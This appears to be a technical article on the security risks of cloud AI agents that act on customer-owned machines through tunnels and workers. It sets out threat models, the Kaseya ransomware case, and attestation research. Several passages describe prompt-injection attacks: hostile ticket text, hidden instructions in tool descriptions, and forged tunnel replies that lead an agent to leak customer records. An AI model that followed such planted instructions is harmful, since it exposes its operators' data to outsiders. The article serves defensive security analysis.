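# Security risks of letting cloud AI agents use models and tools on customer-owned devices

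## What it means for a hosted agent to use a customer's machines

A hosted agent is an AI model that plans and acts in repeated steps on the servers of its vendor, the company that sells the service. By default, the agent runs code in a sandbox, an isolated computer that the vendor supplies, and reaches other services over the public internet. During 2026, several vendors also began letting their agents send work to computers that the customer owns, inside networks that accept no connections from outside. The customer may be a bank with many machines or one developer with a laptop.

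The agent plans on the vendor's servers but carries out some or all of its actions on the customer's hardware. Most of the security questions follow from that split.

### The agent loop and its tools

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, the vendor wraps it in a program called a harness, which runs the agent loop and maintains the agent's session, according to OpenAI's *Architecture*. In each pass through the loop, the model reads its context (its instructions, the conversation and the results so far), chooses an action and receives the result. A single task can keep the loop going for minutes or hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*.

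The model acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, for example "find orders" with a part number. Another program carries out the request, and the model does not need to be told where that program runs. The harness can pass the same call to a sandbox in the vendor's cloud or to a machine in the customer's server room.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, gives these requests a common format. A tool server is a program that offers functions to agents, usually over MCP; vendors call it an "MCP server" in their documents. It sends the agent a list of its functions and then answers calls to them. One tool server might provide access to a database, another to a ticketing system. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer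 kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

A local model is a language model that runs on hardware the customer owns. The hosted agent uses it like any other tool, sending it text and getting text back. The agent remains in charge of the task and calls the local model for part of it.

### One request, there and back

Suppose an employee of a manufacturer asks the hosted agent which customers are still waiting for a delayed part. The answer sits in a database behind the company's firewall. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*, the guide to one such product, and Kurylenko (2026), in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public*, describe the route that the request would take:

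1. The employee's prompt reaches the vendor's servers. The harness puts it into the model's context along with the list of available tools.
2. The model picks the order-lookup function and writes a tool call.
3. The harness sends the call to a relay, a service outside the customer's network where requests wait. OpenAI hosts this relay itself and queues the call there for one particular tunnel.
4. A tunnel client, a small program that the customer runs inside the network, has already opened an outbound HTTPS connection to the relay and asked for work. It collects the call and forwards it to the private tool server.
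5. The tool server queries the database and hands the matching rows to the tunnel client.
6. The tunnel client posts the rows back to the relay. The harness adds them to the model's context, and the model either makes another call or writes its answer to the employee.

The tunnel is a connection that the client opens from inside the customer's network and that carries the vendor's requests in. Because the client opens it, the firewall never has to admit an incoming connection, and the tool server needs no public address. But once the tunnel is up, a model on the vendor's servers chooses which functions to call and with what arguments. The rows from the database also end up on those servers. Kurylenko, writing for OpenAI, states that all requests and responses pass through the endpoint that OpenAI hosts.

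### Three arrangements

Customers can put their machines at an agent's disposal in three ways, and a single deployment may use them all.

| Arrangement | Where planning happens | Where the action happens | What returns to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tool server behind a tunnel | Vendor's servers | The tool server and the systems behind it | The result of each function call |
| Worker | Vendor's servers | A customer-owned machine or container that runs the agent's commands | Command output, file contents, screenshots |
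| Local model | Vendor's servers, apart from the subtask | The customer's model server | The local model's answer |

With a private tool server, the customer decides in advance which functions exist. The agent can look up an order only if someone has written a function for it. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes a variant of the route above in which traffic crosses the network of an outside provider (Cloudflare), and a proxy on the customer's side passes each request to the right tool server. Replit, which sells an agent for building applications, also puts a client in the customer's network. Its tunnel carries both the agent's tool calls and requests from the applications that customers publish (Cuoci, 2026, *Securely connect Replit to your private network*). OpenAI's tunnel client can also call web interfaces that don't use MCP, provided that the customer has listed them beforehand.

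A tunnel does not change where the agent's own code runs. In Anthropic's service, tunnel access and the location of code execution are separate choices, so an agent can work in a cloud sandbox and still query a private database through a tunnel. It can then save the data it fetches to that sandbox and process it there.

A worker is a customer-owned machine or container that runs whatever commands the agent chooses, which gives the agent much more freedom than a tool server's fixed menu. In Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, Anthropic puts each new session in a queue, and a worker on the customer's side claims it and downloads the agent's skills (packaged instructions) and stored memory. The model, which runs on Anthropic's side, then requests tool calls, and the worker runs each one and posts the result back. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* calls the worker an "executor". It can run on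 a laptop, where it executes shell commands, reads and writes files, and uses tool servers installed beside it. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, also lets its workers operate a desktop by clicking and taking screenshots.

The control plane is the set of vendor systems that decide which work goes to which customer machine. The decision is trivial for a single laptop but less so in a large company. Cursor's *Team Pools* describes named pools in which requests wait until a free worker claims them. Labels can send a job to a particular kind of machine, such as one with a graphics processor. Cursor also warns that the agent loop stays in its cloud even when a customer runs a pool.

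OpenAI and Anthropic both let a tool server on a private network connect through the worker instead of through a tunnel. The customer then has one path into its network to manage, but that path also carries arbitrary commands.

The third arrangement, a local model, can use either of these paths. The customer can put the model behind a tool server, list its web interface with the tunnel client, or let a worker call it from the command line. What the vendor receives depends on whether the agent reads the customer's files itself. If the agent reads a contract and then pastes it into a request for the local model to summarize, the contract has already entered the agent's context on the vendor's servers, so using the local model does not keep it from the vendor. If the agent passes only a file name, and a program on the customer's side reads the file and gives it to the local model, only the summary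 leaves the customer's machines, though it may repeat a clause the customer wanted to keep private.

### Execution stays on the premises, results do not

Some launch announcements suggest that customer data is more contained than the documentation supports. In Cursor's launch post, *Run cloud agents in your own infrastructure*, Bazzi wrote that a customer's codebase, tool execution and build artifacts "never leave your environment", but also that results flow back to Cursor for the next round of inference, in which the model reads its context and produces output. *Self-Hosted Machines*, Cursor's current documentation, lists what the worker sends: file contents, terminal output, diffs (line-by-line records of changes), screenshots, results from local tool servers and routing metadata. In a later Cursor post, *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*, Pertschuk wrote more frankly that tool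 outputs may contain code and that Cursor may process and store transcripts of the agent's work.

Both descriptions can be true of the same system, because the full copy of the repository stays on the customer's machine while the parts the agent reads go to the vendor. An agent may read three files to fix a small bug, or most of a program to reorganise it. The split between planning and execution does not limit how much goes to the vendor.

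Anthropic's material has the same gap. Its launch post, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, said that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter, but the documentation for the same feature states that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, about its coding agent, explains most clearly which data stays and which leaves. Checkouts, build artifacts and secrets stay on the customer's infrastructure, while prompts, responses and tool results, including any code the model reads, go to Anthropic, which also stores the session transcript.

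No setting can remove this flow, because a model on the vendor's servers needs the result of each step to choose the next one. Customers can reduce it by using queries that return a count instead of the rows, or scripts that filter a log on the worker so that the full log isn't sent. A Cursor customer can also block the storage addresses to which workers upload screenshots and videos, but Cursor says that tool calls and results are still sent. Cursor's Privacy Mode rules out training on the customer's code, but the code still goes to the vendor's servers.

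Anthropic's hosted service keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, and it does not qualify for the company's zero-data-retention terms. Anthropic now also lets customers run the whole Managed Agents service on their own infrastructure, and that version can qualify. This option came after the May launch, when The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* reported that a fully on-premises deployment was impossible. Cursor says that it is not an on-premises product.

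### Why customers want it, and when it arrived

Customers usually let a hosted agent use their machines because it needs resources on their private network. A coding agent that cannot reach the internal package registry cannot build the program, and a support agent that cannot see orders can answer few questions. Kurylenko argues that the older ways of providing access each have a drawback: a public endpoint weakens the network boundary, a third-party tunnel adds another company to trust, and a VPN connects far more than the task needs. Some customers also have written policies that require code to run on their own premises. Others need hardware that the vendor's cloud lacks, such as Macs for building iPhone apps. Money Forward, a financial services company quoted in Cursor's launch post, was preparing to let nearly 1,000 engineers use Slack to start agents on machines the company controls.

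Cursor and Anthropic steer most customers toward the vendor's own hosting rather than customer-owned machines. Cursor's *Choose where Cloud Agents run* states that its hosting meets the requirements of over 80% of customers, and Anthropic strongly recommends its hosted option for most enterprises that use its coding agent.

Cursor came first, launching self-hosted cloud agents on 25 March 2026 (ChatAI, *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Cloud Agents to Run AI Code in Private Networks*, 2026). They were generally available from the start. The product is now called Self-Hosted Machines, and shared pools require an Enterprise plan.

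Anthropic and OpenAI both followed with releases on 19 May. ChatAI's *Claude Managed Agents Can Now Run Inside Your Company’s Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released self-hosted sandboxes in public beta and MCP tunnels as a research preview for customers who request access. The sandboxes were still in beta at the end of November. Anthropic still described the tunnels as a research preview on 28 July, and its documentation offers them "as-is", with no commitment on uptime or support. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the release of Secure MCP Tunnel for enterprise customers on 19 May, and OpenAI's guide to the product does not label it as beta.

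OpenAI added workers to its platform later, announcing them in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) on 10 September. The API lets developers attach their own infrastructure to an agent loop that OpenAI runs, and it was still in public beta on 30 October. Anthropic had extended self-hosting to its coding agent in August, also as a public beta. Replit announced its tunnels on 11 November, and customers must request early access.

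### The manufacturer

The manufacturer with the delayed part is fictional and serves as the running example. It makes industrial pumps, and its support staff use one hosted agent for several jobs. The agent reads support tickets, which anyone can submit through a form on the company's website, and looks up orders and contact details in the customer database. When a question depends on what a customer has agreed to, the agent uses a local model in the company's machine room to summarise the contract. A tool server fetches the document, so the agent receives only the summary. When a ticket reports a fault in the software that controls a pump, the agent runs the test suite on an engineer's workstation. The workstation is a worker with its own outbound connection to the vendor.

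Two tunnels carry the rest of the traffic. Tunnel A serves ordinary tools (the ticketing system and the parts catalogue), and tunnel B serves restricted ones (the customer database and the contract summariser). Each tunnel has its own client and credentials, and the query about the delayed part goes through tunnel B. The same agent uses both tunnels, so its context on the vendor's servers can contain both a ticket written by a stranger and a row from the customer database while the model decides what to do next.

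## Who could attack the arrangement, and what each could gain

Several kinds of people could use the agent's access to harm the manufacturer, including some who need only a web browser and others who would need to work for the vendor.

### What there is to take

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks on systems built on language models and defences for them. They sort the threats by whether someone reads what they shouldn't (confidentiality), changes what they shouldn't (integrity) or stops the system from working (availability).

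The manufacturer's confidential data includes its customer database, its contracts and the source code of its pump software. Session transcripts on the vendor's servers also contain parts of all three, so a thief may not need to access the manufacturer's network.

An attacker may gain more from being able to change systems than from the data. Anyone who can change the code on the engineer's workstation could alter software that later controls pumps in other companies' plants.

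Credentials are valuable to an attacker because of the systems they unlock. The manufacturer holds keys for each tunnel client, a key for the worker and whatever passwords the tool servers use to reach the databases behind them. The agent itself can reach some of these. Anthropic tells customers to keep their API key off the machine that runs the worker, because the agent's tool calls could read it there.

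An intruder could also run jobs on the manufacturer's graphics processor, which serves the local model, or attack other companies from the manufacturer's network address. Support staff cannot answer customers if the agent loses its connection to the order database, so an extortionist could cut that connection and demand money to restore it.

### Attackers and their starting points

| Source of harm | Starting access | Boundary crossed | Worst plausible result for the manufacturer | Who can prevent it |
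|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who writes text the agent reads | The public ticket form | From ticket text to instructions that the model follows | The agent copies customer records into a reply to the outsider | The manufacturer, by limiting what one session can read and send; the vendor in part, by making the model harder to fool |
| Malicious tool supplier | A tool server that the manufacturer installed | From one tool to the agent's context and to neighbouring machines | The parts-catalogue server keeps a copy of every query and attacks other machines on the network | The manufacturer, by vetting suppliers and fencing off each tool server |
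| Thief of tunnel credentials | Stolen keys | From the internet to the manufacturer's end of the tunnel | The thief reads queries meant for the customer database and sends back false orders | The manufacturer, by guarding and replacing keys |
| Dishonest employee | A legitimate account with the agent | From the employee's permissions to the agent's wider ones | A clerk collects every customer's contract terms before joining a competitor | The manufacturer |
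| Network carrier | Encrypted traffic in transit | None, if the encryption holds | The carrier learns when staff use tunnel B, and can cut both tunnels | The vendor, by encrypting traffic and choosing the carrier |
| Intruder or insider at the vendor | Session records or the control plane | From the vendor's systems into every connected customer | Sabotaged pump software, a stolen customer database and an encrypted workstation | The vendor; the manufacturer can only limit the damage |
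| The agent's own error | The access it already has | None | The agent deletes an engineer's work or breaks the pump software | The manufacturer, through narrow permissions and backups; the vendor in part, through a more reliable model |

The outsider has the easiest attack, which is prompt injection: hostile text that the model treats as instructions. It requires no stolen password or flaw in the tunnel, and anyone can submit text through the ticket form.

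A tool supplier already has a program running inside the customer's network. The program's descriptions of its functions also go into the model's context, where they can carry hidden instructions. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends that each tool server offer only the functions and data its job requires. It also recommends restricting the customer-side proxy to the smallest possible range of internal addresses, so that nobody can use the tunnel to reach unrelated machines.

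Anthropic accepts connections to its tunnels' hostnames only from Claude, its model service, so a credential thief cannot connect to the manufacturer's database through the tunnel from their own computer. The thief would have to pose as the customer's proxy, which requires both the tunnel token and one of the private keys that protect the encrypted connection.

The clerk's attack works if the agent queries the database with its own broad permissions and nobody checks who asked the question. An administrator could do more harm, for example by attaching tunnel B to an agent that doesn't need customer data. Anthropic therefore advises companies to require single sign-on for administrators who manage tunnels, so that the company's own identity system controls their sessions.

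The carrier's access depends on the vendor. Cloudflare carries the traffic for Anthropic's tunnels, and Anthropic says Cloudflare cannot read the requests or responses. Cloudflare does receive the internet address of the machine running the tunnel client, a fingerprint of that machine, the tunnel's subdomain, and the timing and volume of traffic. It could guess from the timing and volume alone when the manufacturer's support desk is busy. Anthropic's agreement with Cloudflare restricts how Cloudflare may use this information. Cloudflare does not promise that the connection will stay up.

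OpenAI runs both the relay and the model, so its customers don't have to trust a separate relay operator, but a single break-in could expose both.

### An intruder inside the vendor

An intruder at the vendor needs none of the manufacturer's passwords. The damage depends on which of the vendor's systems the intruder reaches.

In the mildest case, an employee of the vendor can only read stored sessions. That employee could still copy order rows, contract summaries and pieces of the pump software from the transcripts. The manufacturer's logs would not record the copying, because it would happen outside the manufacturer's network.

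An intruder who controls where work goes can do more harm. If the intruder adds a job to the queue, the engineer's workstation claims it like any other. The intruder could then read the source code, collect any credentials on the machine, encrypt its files, or make a small change to the pump software.

The tunnels give the intruder less freedom, because the tool servers run only the functions the manufacturer has published. But the intruder could still call the order lookup for every customer and ask the summariser about every contract. Keeping tickets on tunnel A and customer data on tunnel B does not help here, because both tunnels lead to the same vendor.

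The three layers of protection Anthropic lists for its tunnels mostly guard against attackers who don't control its backend. Mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity with certificates, keeps strangers from reaching the tunnel through the carrier. A second encrypted connection runs inside that one, from Anthropic's backend to the customer's proxy, and stops the carrier from reading the contents. An intruder who controls the backend is already at the trusted end of both connections.

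The remaining layer is OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens with limited permissions. Customers can require it at each tool server, which could limit the intruder to what a token allows. However, the customer gives that token to Anthropic so that the agent can use it, and an intruder with enough control of the backend could probably use it too.

Anthropic also supplies the proxy software that runs inside the customer's network, so a corrupted release would give an attacker another way in. It recommends pinning each software image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so that customers run exactly the version they selected. Pinning stops someone from quietly swapping the image, but it doesn't protect a customer who selects a release that is already corrupted.

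This attacker can reach more victims than any other in the table. Whoever controls the control plane can send hostile work to every customer with a worker online, whereas a ticket containing hostile text reaches one manufacturer.

### Kaseya, July 2021

Something similar happened in 2021 to users of VSA, a product made by the software company Kaseya. Managed service providers, which run IT for other businesses, use VSA to install software and automate tasks on their clients' computers from a central server. The security company Sophos explained that this server was such an attractive target because any computer attached to it performs whatever task the server requests "without question".

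On 2 July, attackers exploited previously unknown flaws in VSA to bypass its authentication and run commands, according to Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details*. They then used the product's standard functions to deploy ransomware, software that encrypts files so that its operators can demand payment. Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had modified VSA's code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* likewise says that the attack caused Kaseya's own production functions to push the ransomware onto computers in customers' networks.

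Kaseya counted fewer than 60 direct victims among its customers, and fewer than 1,500 businesses downstream of them. At those upper limits, each compromised customer gave access to about 25 other businesses on average. The US charges gave a total of up to 1,500 (Hosenball and Singh, 2021). From its own evidence, Sophos found more than 70 affected service providers but only about 350 further organisations. The counts differ, but there is no dispute that the attack spread through Kaseya's customers to other businesses. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, who was charged with the attack, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 13 years and seven months in prison, a sentence that covered more than 2,500 ransomware attacks in all (U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*).

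Customers whom the attackers never reached also lost service. Kaseya shut down its hosted version of VSA on 2 July as a precaution and did not have all hosted customers back online until the early hours of 12 July, according to its *Important Notice August 4th, 2021* (2021). Before restarting, it deleted every job that had been waiting in the queue at the shutdown. It also gave customers with their own servers a tool to clear their accumulated tasks. After a break-in, a hosted agent's vendor would also have to clear its queue, because a worker that reconnects could otherwise pick up a hostile job left there days earlier.

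The Kaseya attackers broke into VSA servers that customers ran on their own premises. A hosted agent's control plane is more like Kaseya's hosted service, where the company found no evidence that any customer had been compromised. The attack is therefore good evidence of what happens once someone controls a system that sends trusted commands, but not of how likely a well-defended vendor is to lose control of one.

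Centralisation means an attacker would need one break-in at the vendor instead of dozens at its customers. It can also help the vendor respond to an attack. Kaseya could switch off its hosted servers itself, but it had to send notices asking everyone else to shut theirs down.

VSA also had far more power over the machines it managed than a typical tool server gives an agent. An attacker can't install ransomware through a function that only looks up orders. The engineer's workstation is a closer match, particularly if the worker runs under the engineer's own account and isn't isolated from the rest of the machine. In one respect, the agent's vendor is the more valuable target, because it stores transcripts full of customer data that a thief could take without sending out any commands.

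The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, which includes guidance for businesses that let an outside provider into their networks. Much of it applies easily to agents. CISA advises customers to keep the provider's accounts out of administrator groups, restrict them to the systems they manage and disable them when not in use. For the manufacturer, that would mean running the worker under a limited account and disconnecting it when no tests are due. CISA also tells customers to monitor the provider's connections with their own systems and keep backups disconnected from the network. The manufacturer's own monitoring matters most if the vendor is compromised, because the manufacturer could then not rely on the vendor's record of what the agent did.

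### How vendors divide the responsibility

Anthropic publishes how responsibilities for its tunnels are divided between itself and the customer. Anthropic is responsible for controlling access to the tunnel, checking the customer's certificate before connecting, and sending Claude's requests only to tunnels that belong to the customer's organisation. The customer must protect the tokens and private keys, renew certificates, set up OAuth on every tool server, and restrict what the proxy and the tool servers can reach. The customer is also responsible for all content that passes through the tunnel.

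Anthropic's *Security model* divides responsibility for workers in a similar way. Anthropic secures the sessions and the work queue, keeps customers separate from one another and limits what goes into the agent's context. The customer secures the machine. Anthropic does not inspect the worker's software image, but recommends running it without administrator rights and with a read-only system disk. The customer's firewall determines which outside addresses a compromised command could contact.

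Anthropic also limits each worker's key to the queue of one environment, and it suggests a separate workspace and environment for each trust boundary if a customer runs untrusted code. The manufacturer could follow that advice by giving the pump software its own environment. A thief who stole the key from the workstation could not then access work queued for other machines, although an intruder in the control plane would not need the key.

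OpenAI says access to its tunnels is based on the customer's existing organisation and workspace. The tunnel client identifies itself with an API key and, if the customer requires it, a certificate.

This division of work is sensible because each side looks after the machines it controls, but it requires the customer to trust that the vendor does its part. The manufacturer can test its own firewall, but it cannot directly test whether the vendor's work queue is intact or whether the vendor keeps customers separate from one another.

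Anthropic's list also requires customers to notify Anthropic if they suspect a breach. It does not require Anthropic to notify customers, though an individual contract might. CISA advises customers to insist on a contract that requires the provider to report confirmed or suspected incidents on its own infrastructure.

Anthropic also wrote its instructions for a suspected breach as if the intruder were on the customer's side. They tell the customer to stop the tunnel software, detach the tool servers from sessions, archive the tunnel in Anthropic's console, contact Anthropic, replace credentials and review the logs. If the intruder were inside Anthropic, the manufacturer could rely only on the steps it carries out on its own machines, such as stopping the tunnel software.

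### Whether attestation would reduce the trust

Attestation could give the customer some evidence about the software on the vendor's side. A processor that supports it computes a digest of the software as it loads and signs a report containing that digest. A remote user checks the signature against the chip maker's keys and compares the digest with the expected one. If someone has altered the software, the digests differ, and the user can refuse to send data.

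*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a prototype designed to protect cloud-hosted agents from an attacker who controls the cloud's infrastructure, including the host operating system, network and storage. Omega runs the agents inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud operator cannot read it. It runs the language model on a graphics processor with similar protection.

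The user first sends Omega a random number. Omega returns a signed report that includes the number, which shows that the report is fresh, and digests of the graphics processor's own report and of an encryption key. After the user verifies the report, the user and Omega agree on a shared key and encrypt every later request with it. After each task, Omega returns a shorter report covering the user's input, the policy in force, the result, and the model and agent code that produced it. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to confirm that a valid report guarantees that a genuine Omega instance computed the result, provided that the hardware and its signing system work correctly.

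Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of that work, and each new input and output added about 0.2 seconds. On a benchmark of web tasks, Omega was on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, which are lighter and less isolated. These comparisons leave out the time to compute digests. The prototype also lacked the hardware barriers that would separate agents from Omega's control software, though Bodea and colleagues estimate that these would add almost nothing to the running time. They also ran the tests without the trusted boot process on which the full chain of proof depends.

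Bodea and colleagues tested Omega by planting malicious instructions in an agent's context and measuring how often it made the harmful tool call. The five kinds of attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without protection, and never with Omega's policies on. The policies are rules that a separate program checks before each call, such as a list of permitted files or a limit of one purchase. Attestation can prove that the right rules were in force, but it does not block harmful calls itself.

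The zero should also be read with caution, because Bodea and colleagues used mock tools and wrote a policy for each attack they tested. For one kind of attack, the policy asked the user to approve the action. They counted that as a successful defence, which assumes that the user notices the problem and refuses. The policies did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. The strongest of the three models made the correct tool call 99% of the time in normal use, 71.2% with the malicious text present and 81% with the policy added.

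Attestation would probably have helped very little against an attack like the one on Kaseya's customers. The attackers exploited flaws in genuine VSA software, so an attestation report from a hijacked server would have shown exactly the code that Kaseya had shipped. Omega has the same limit by design. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as expected once it passes its check, and they don't try to defend against its later compromise. They also exclude physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing.

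Attestation would protect better against an intruder who replaces the vendor's software, or a technician who tries to read the agent's memory, than against an insider who slips malicious code into an official release. In the insider's case, the vendor would publish the malicious version's digest as the expected one. A digest only identifies the code, so someone independent still has to inspect it and judge whether it is safe. Omega's threat model also treats the cloud operator, the model's supplier and the agent's supplier as separate parties, whereas a hosted agent's vendor fills at least two of those roles.

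For the manufacturer, the tunnel client and the worker would have to perform the check and reject any call without a valid report. Anthropic's three layers do not include such a check. The API key and certificate that OpenAI's client presents prove the customer's identity to OpenAI but do not show the customer what code OpenAI is running.

The manufacturer could get much of the benefit of Omega's policies without special hardware by enforcing similar rules at a gateway, a checkpoint on its own side of the tunnel. A gateway that caps order lookups at 50 an hour applies the cap whether the request comes from the agent, a hostile ticket or an intruder at the vendor. It cannot protect the rows it lets through, but the kind of hardware Omega uses could still hide them from the people who run the vendor's servers.

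## How a tunnel carries requests, and what stolen credentials allow

Vendors describe their tunnels as outbound-only, meaning that the customer's side opens the connection. According to Anthropic's *Architecture and components*, the term applies only to the connection, and requests travel from Anthropic into the customer's network. Cloudflare, whose network carries Anthropic's tunnels, therefore overstates the protection when it advertises its own tunnel product with the words "No attack surface".

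### What "outbound-only" leaves open

A tunnel removes the public port. A server that accepts connections from the internet has to listen on a port at a public address, where strangers scanning the internet will find it. They can then guess passwords, or exploit a flaw in the software without logging in. They can't attack the manufacturer's order database this way, because it has no public address.

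The agent can still trigger actions inside the network. If it calls a function that cancels an order, the tool server cancels the order, whichever side opened the connection. The firewall doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI's tunnel delivers the agent's call as the reply to a request from the tunnel client, then sends the database's answer out as a new request. Nearly all firewalls admit replies to outgoing requests, such as the web pages a browser asks for, so they also admit the call.

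Firewall logs show an encrypted connection to OpenAI, but not what the agent did over it, such as how many orders it looked up. By default, the client connects to api.openai.com on port 443, like any other program that uses OpenAI's models, so a network administrator can't easily tell a tunnel from ordinary use. Anthropic's tunnels are easier to spot and block because they use port 7844 and a published range of addresses.

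Staff may therefore open tunnels without telling anyone. Kurylenko presents it as an advantage that a developer can connect a tool server on a laptop without waiting for a firewall change. OpenAI also supports tunnels for personal accounts, so an engineer at the manufacturer could probably connect an internal tool server to one, and the company's OpenAI administrators would have no record of it.

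### OpenAI's queue

The query about the delayed part waits in OpenAI's queue until the tunnel client collects it. The client uses long polling. It sends a request, identifying itself with an API key, and if no work is waiting, the server holds the request open for a while. According to OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026), the client collects work from one web address and posts the results to another.

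Kurylenko's reasons for this design are that company firewalls and web proxies already handle outgoing HTTPS, and that the client can ask for only as much work as it can process. Each call must finish within 120 seconds, including its time in the queue. OpenAI also limits each calling application to 600 requests a minute per tunnel. This limit protects the service but does little to protect the data, since an agent looking up one order per request could still fetch 36,000 orders in an hour.

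HTTPS encrypts the traffic between the client and OpenAI, so internet providers along the way can observe its timing and volume but not its contents. OpenAI describes no further layer of encryption, so its tunnel service can presumably read every call and answer. OpenAI's *Onboarding Guide* confirms that authorization headers, which carry access tokens for the tool server, also pass through the service.

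Whoever runs the manufacturer's own web proxy may also be able to read order lookups and access tokens as they pass through it. Some companies decrypt outgoing HTTPS traffic to inspect it, and they install their own certificate on each computer so that programs accept the interception. OpenAI's client supports such certificates.

### Anthropic's session within a session

In Anthropic's tunnels, the encrypted connection that keeps calls secret from Cloudflare runs inside another one. Both use TLS, the protocol that protects HTTPS connections. On the customer's side, Cloudflare's open-source connector, cloudflared, runs beside Anthropic's proxy. A call goes through these steps:

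1. The connector opens connections to Cloudflare's servers and presents the tunnel token. Cloudflare says that each tunnel keeps four connections open to two of its data centres.
2. The agent calls a function. Anthropic connects to Cloudflare, and each side shows the other a certificate. Anthropic addresses the call to a hostname such as orders.abc123.tunnel.anthropic.com, in which "orders" stands for one tool server.
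3. Cloudflare sends the traffic down the open connection to the connector, which hands it to the proxy.
4. Anthropic and the proxy set up a second TLS session inside this connection. The proxy presents a certificate, and Anthropic checks its hostname, its dates and its signature. The signature must come from a certificate authority (CA), a signing key and certificate that the customer has registered with Anthropic.
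5. The proxy decrypts the call, looks up the hostname in its list of routes, checks that the tool server's address is in a permitted range and forwards the call.
6. The answer returns along the same path.

Anthropic, the proxy and the tool server can read the calls and answers. Someone on the internal network may be able to read them too, because the example routes in Anthropic's *Set up an MCP tunnel* use unencrypted HTTP between the proxy and the tool server. Customers can use HTTPS instead if they configure which certificates the proxy should trust.

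Besides the timing and volume of traffic, Cloudflare may learn the names of individual tool servers, because Anthropic addresses each call to a full hostname. This is an inference, since Anthropic lists only the tunnel's own subdomain among the data Cloudflare receives. A cautious customer could give routes uninformative names, such as "b2" instead of "contracts".

In the inner session, the proxy proves its identity to Anthropic, but Anthropic apparently doesn't prove its identity to the proxy. The proxy settings in Anthropic's *MCP tunnels reference* include the proxy's own certificate and key, but no setting for checking the caller's certificate. Unless the proxy has a built-in check that Anthropic doesn't document, it relies on Cloudflare to admit only Anthropic. In that case, a dishonest insider at Cloudflare could start a separate session with the proxy and call the manufacturer's tools,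 even without being able to read Anthropic's calls. A tool server that requires an access token would reject the insider's calls, which is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice to set up OAuth on every tool server.

### What each credential proves

| Credential | Who checks it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's web certificate | The tunnel client | The client has reached OpenAI |
| OpenAI runtime API key | OpenAI | The client may use the tunnel |
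| OpenAI client certificate (optional) | OpenAI | The client also holds a particular private key |
| OpenAI admin key | OpenAI | The holder may create, change and delete tunnels |
| Anthropic tunnel token | Cloudflare | The connector belongs to this tunnel |
| Anthropic's client certificate | Cloudflare | The caller is Anthropic |
| Proxy's certificate and private key | Anthropic | The program at the end of the tunnel is the customer's proxy |
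| CA certificate and private key | Anthropic | The customer approved the proxy's certificate |
| Anthropic Tunnels API credential | Anthropic | The holder may manage tunnels |
| OAuth access token | The tool server | The caller has certain permissions on that server |

The tunnel ID in OpenAI's system identifies which queue OpenAI should use and is not a credential. People paste it into settings pages when they connect a tool. The tool server can identify the employee who asked the question only from the access token, not from any of the tunnel credentials.

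### Theft of the tunnel token alone

Cloudflare's *Tunnel permissions* states that anyone with a tunnel's token can run the tunnel. The developer tutorial *Publish a service* warns that a connector started with the token receives the tunnel's traffic. Several connectors can share one tunnel, so someone who stole the token could run a connector alongside the manufacturer's and receive some of the calls.

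In Anthropic's design, the thief would receive only an attempt to start the inner TLS session. When this step fails, Anthropic's *Troubleshoot MCP tunnels* tells customers to check that the registered CA signed the proxy's certificate. The thief has no certificate signed by that CA, so the session would fail before Anthropic sends the call.

Anthropic doesn't discuss what else the token allows, but its design suggests that the thief would also learn when calls arrive, and that each call reaching the thief's connector would fail. The manufacturer's staff would see tunnel B work intermittently. The token doesn't let the thief send calls into the network, because it only authorises a program to receive them. Replacing the token prevents new connections with the stolen one, but according to Cloudflare's *Tunnel tokens*, a connector that is already online stays connected until someone restarts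 it or forces it off.

### Theft of a TLS private key alone

A thief with the proxy's certificate and private key could pass Anthropic's check but would have no way to receive the calls.

The key would help someone who can already intercept the traffic, such as an insider at Cloudflare. That person could pose as the proxy to Anthropic, read each call and pass it on to the real proxy. If the proxy doesn't check who is calling, the insider would also see the answers, and the staff would notice nothing. The key would probably not decrypt traffic recorded earlier, because modern TLS creates fresh keys for every session, but Anthropic does not state which TLS version the inner session uses.

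How long a stolen private key stays useful depends on which key it is. The proxy's key is useful only until the proxy's certificate expires, and that certificate lasts 90 days by default. The CA's key lets the thief sign new proxy certificates for as long as the CA is valid, which Anthropic's setup program sets to five years.

### Theft of both

An attacker who steals the token and a private key can run a connector and a fake proxy on any computer. Anthropic warns that the attacker could then read the contents of requests, including OAuth tokens.

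The thief would see the agent's requests but not the database's responses. A request might reveal that the manufacturer is checking one customer's orders for a particular part. To learn what the customer ordered, the thief would have to query the database, which still can't be reached from outside the network. A captured access token might help if it also works on a service with a public address, or if the thief later gets into the network.

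Anthropic's warning covers only reading, but a program that can pose as the proxy can also send false answers, which would probably do more harm. It could report that no orders are waiting, and an employee would pass this on to a customer. It could also put instructions for the agent into a reply.

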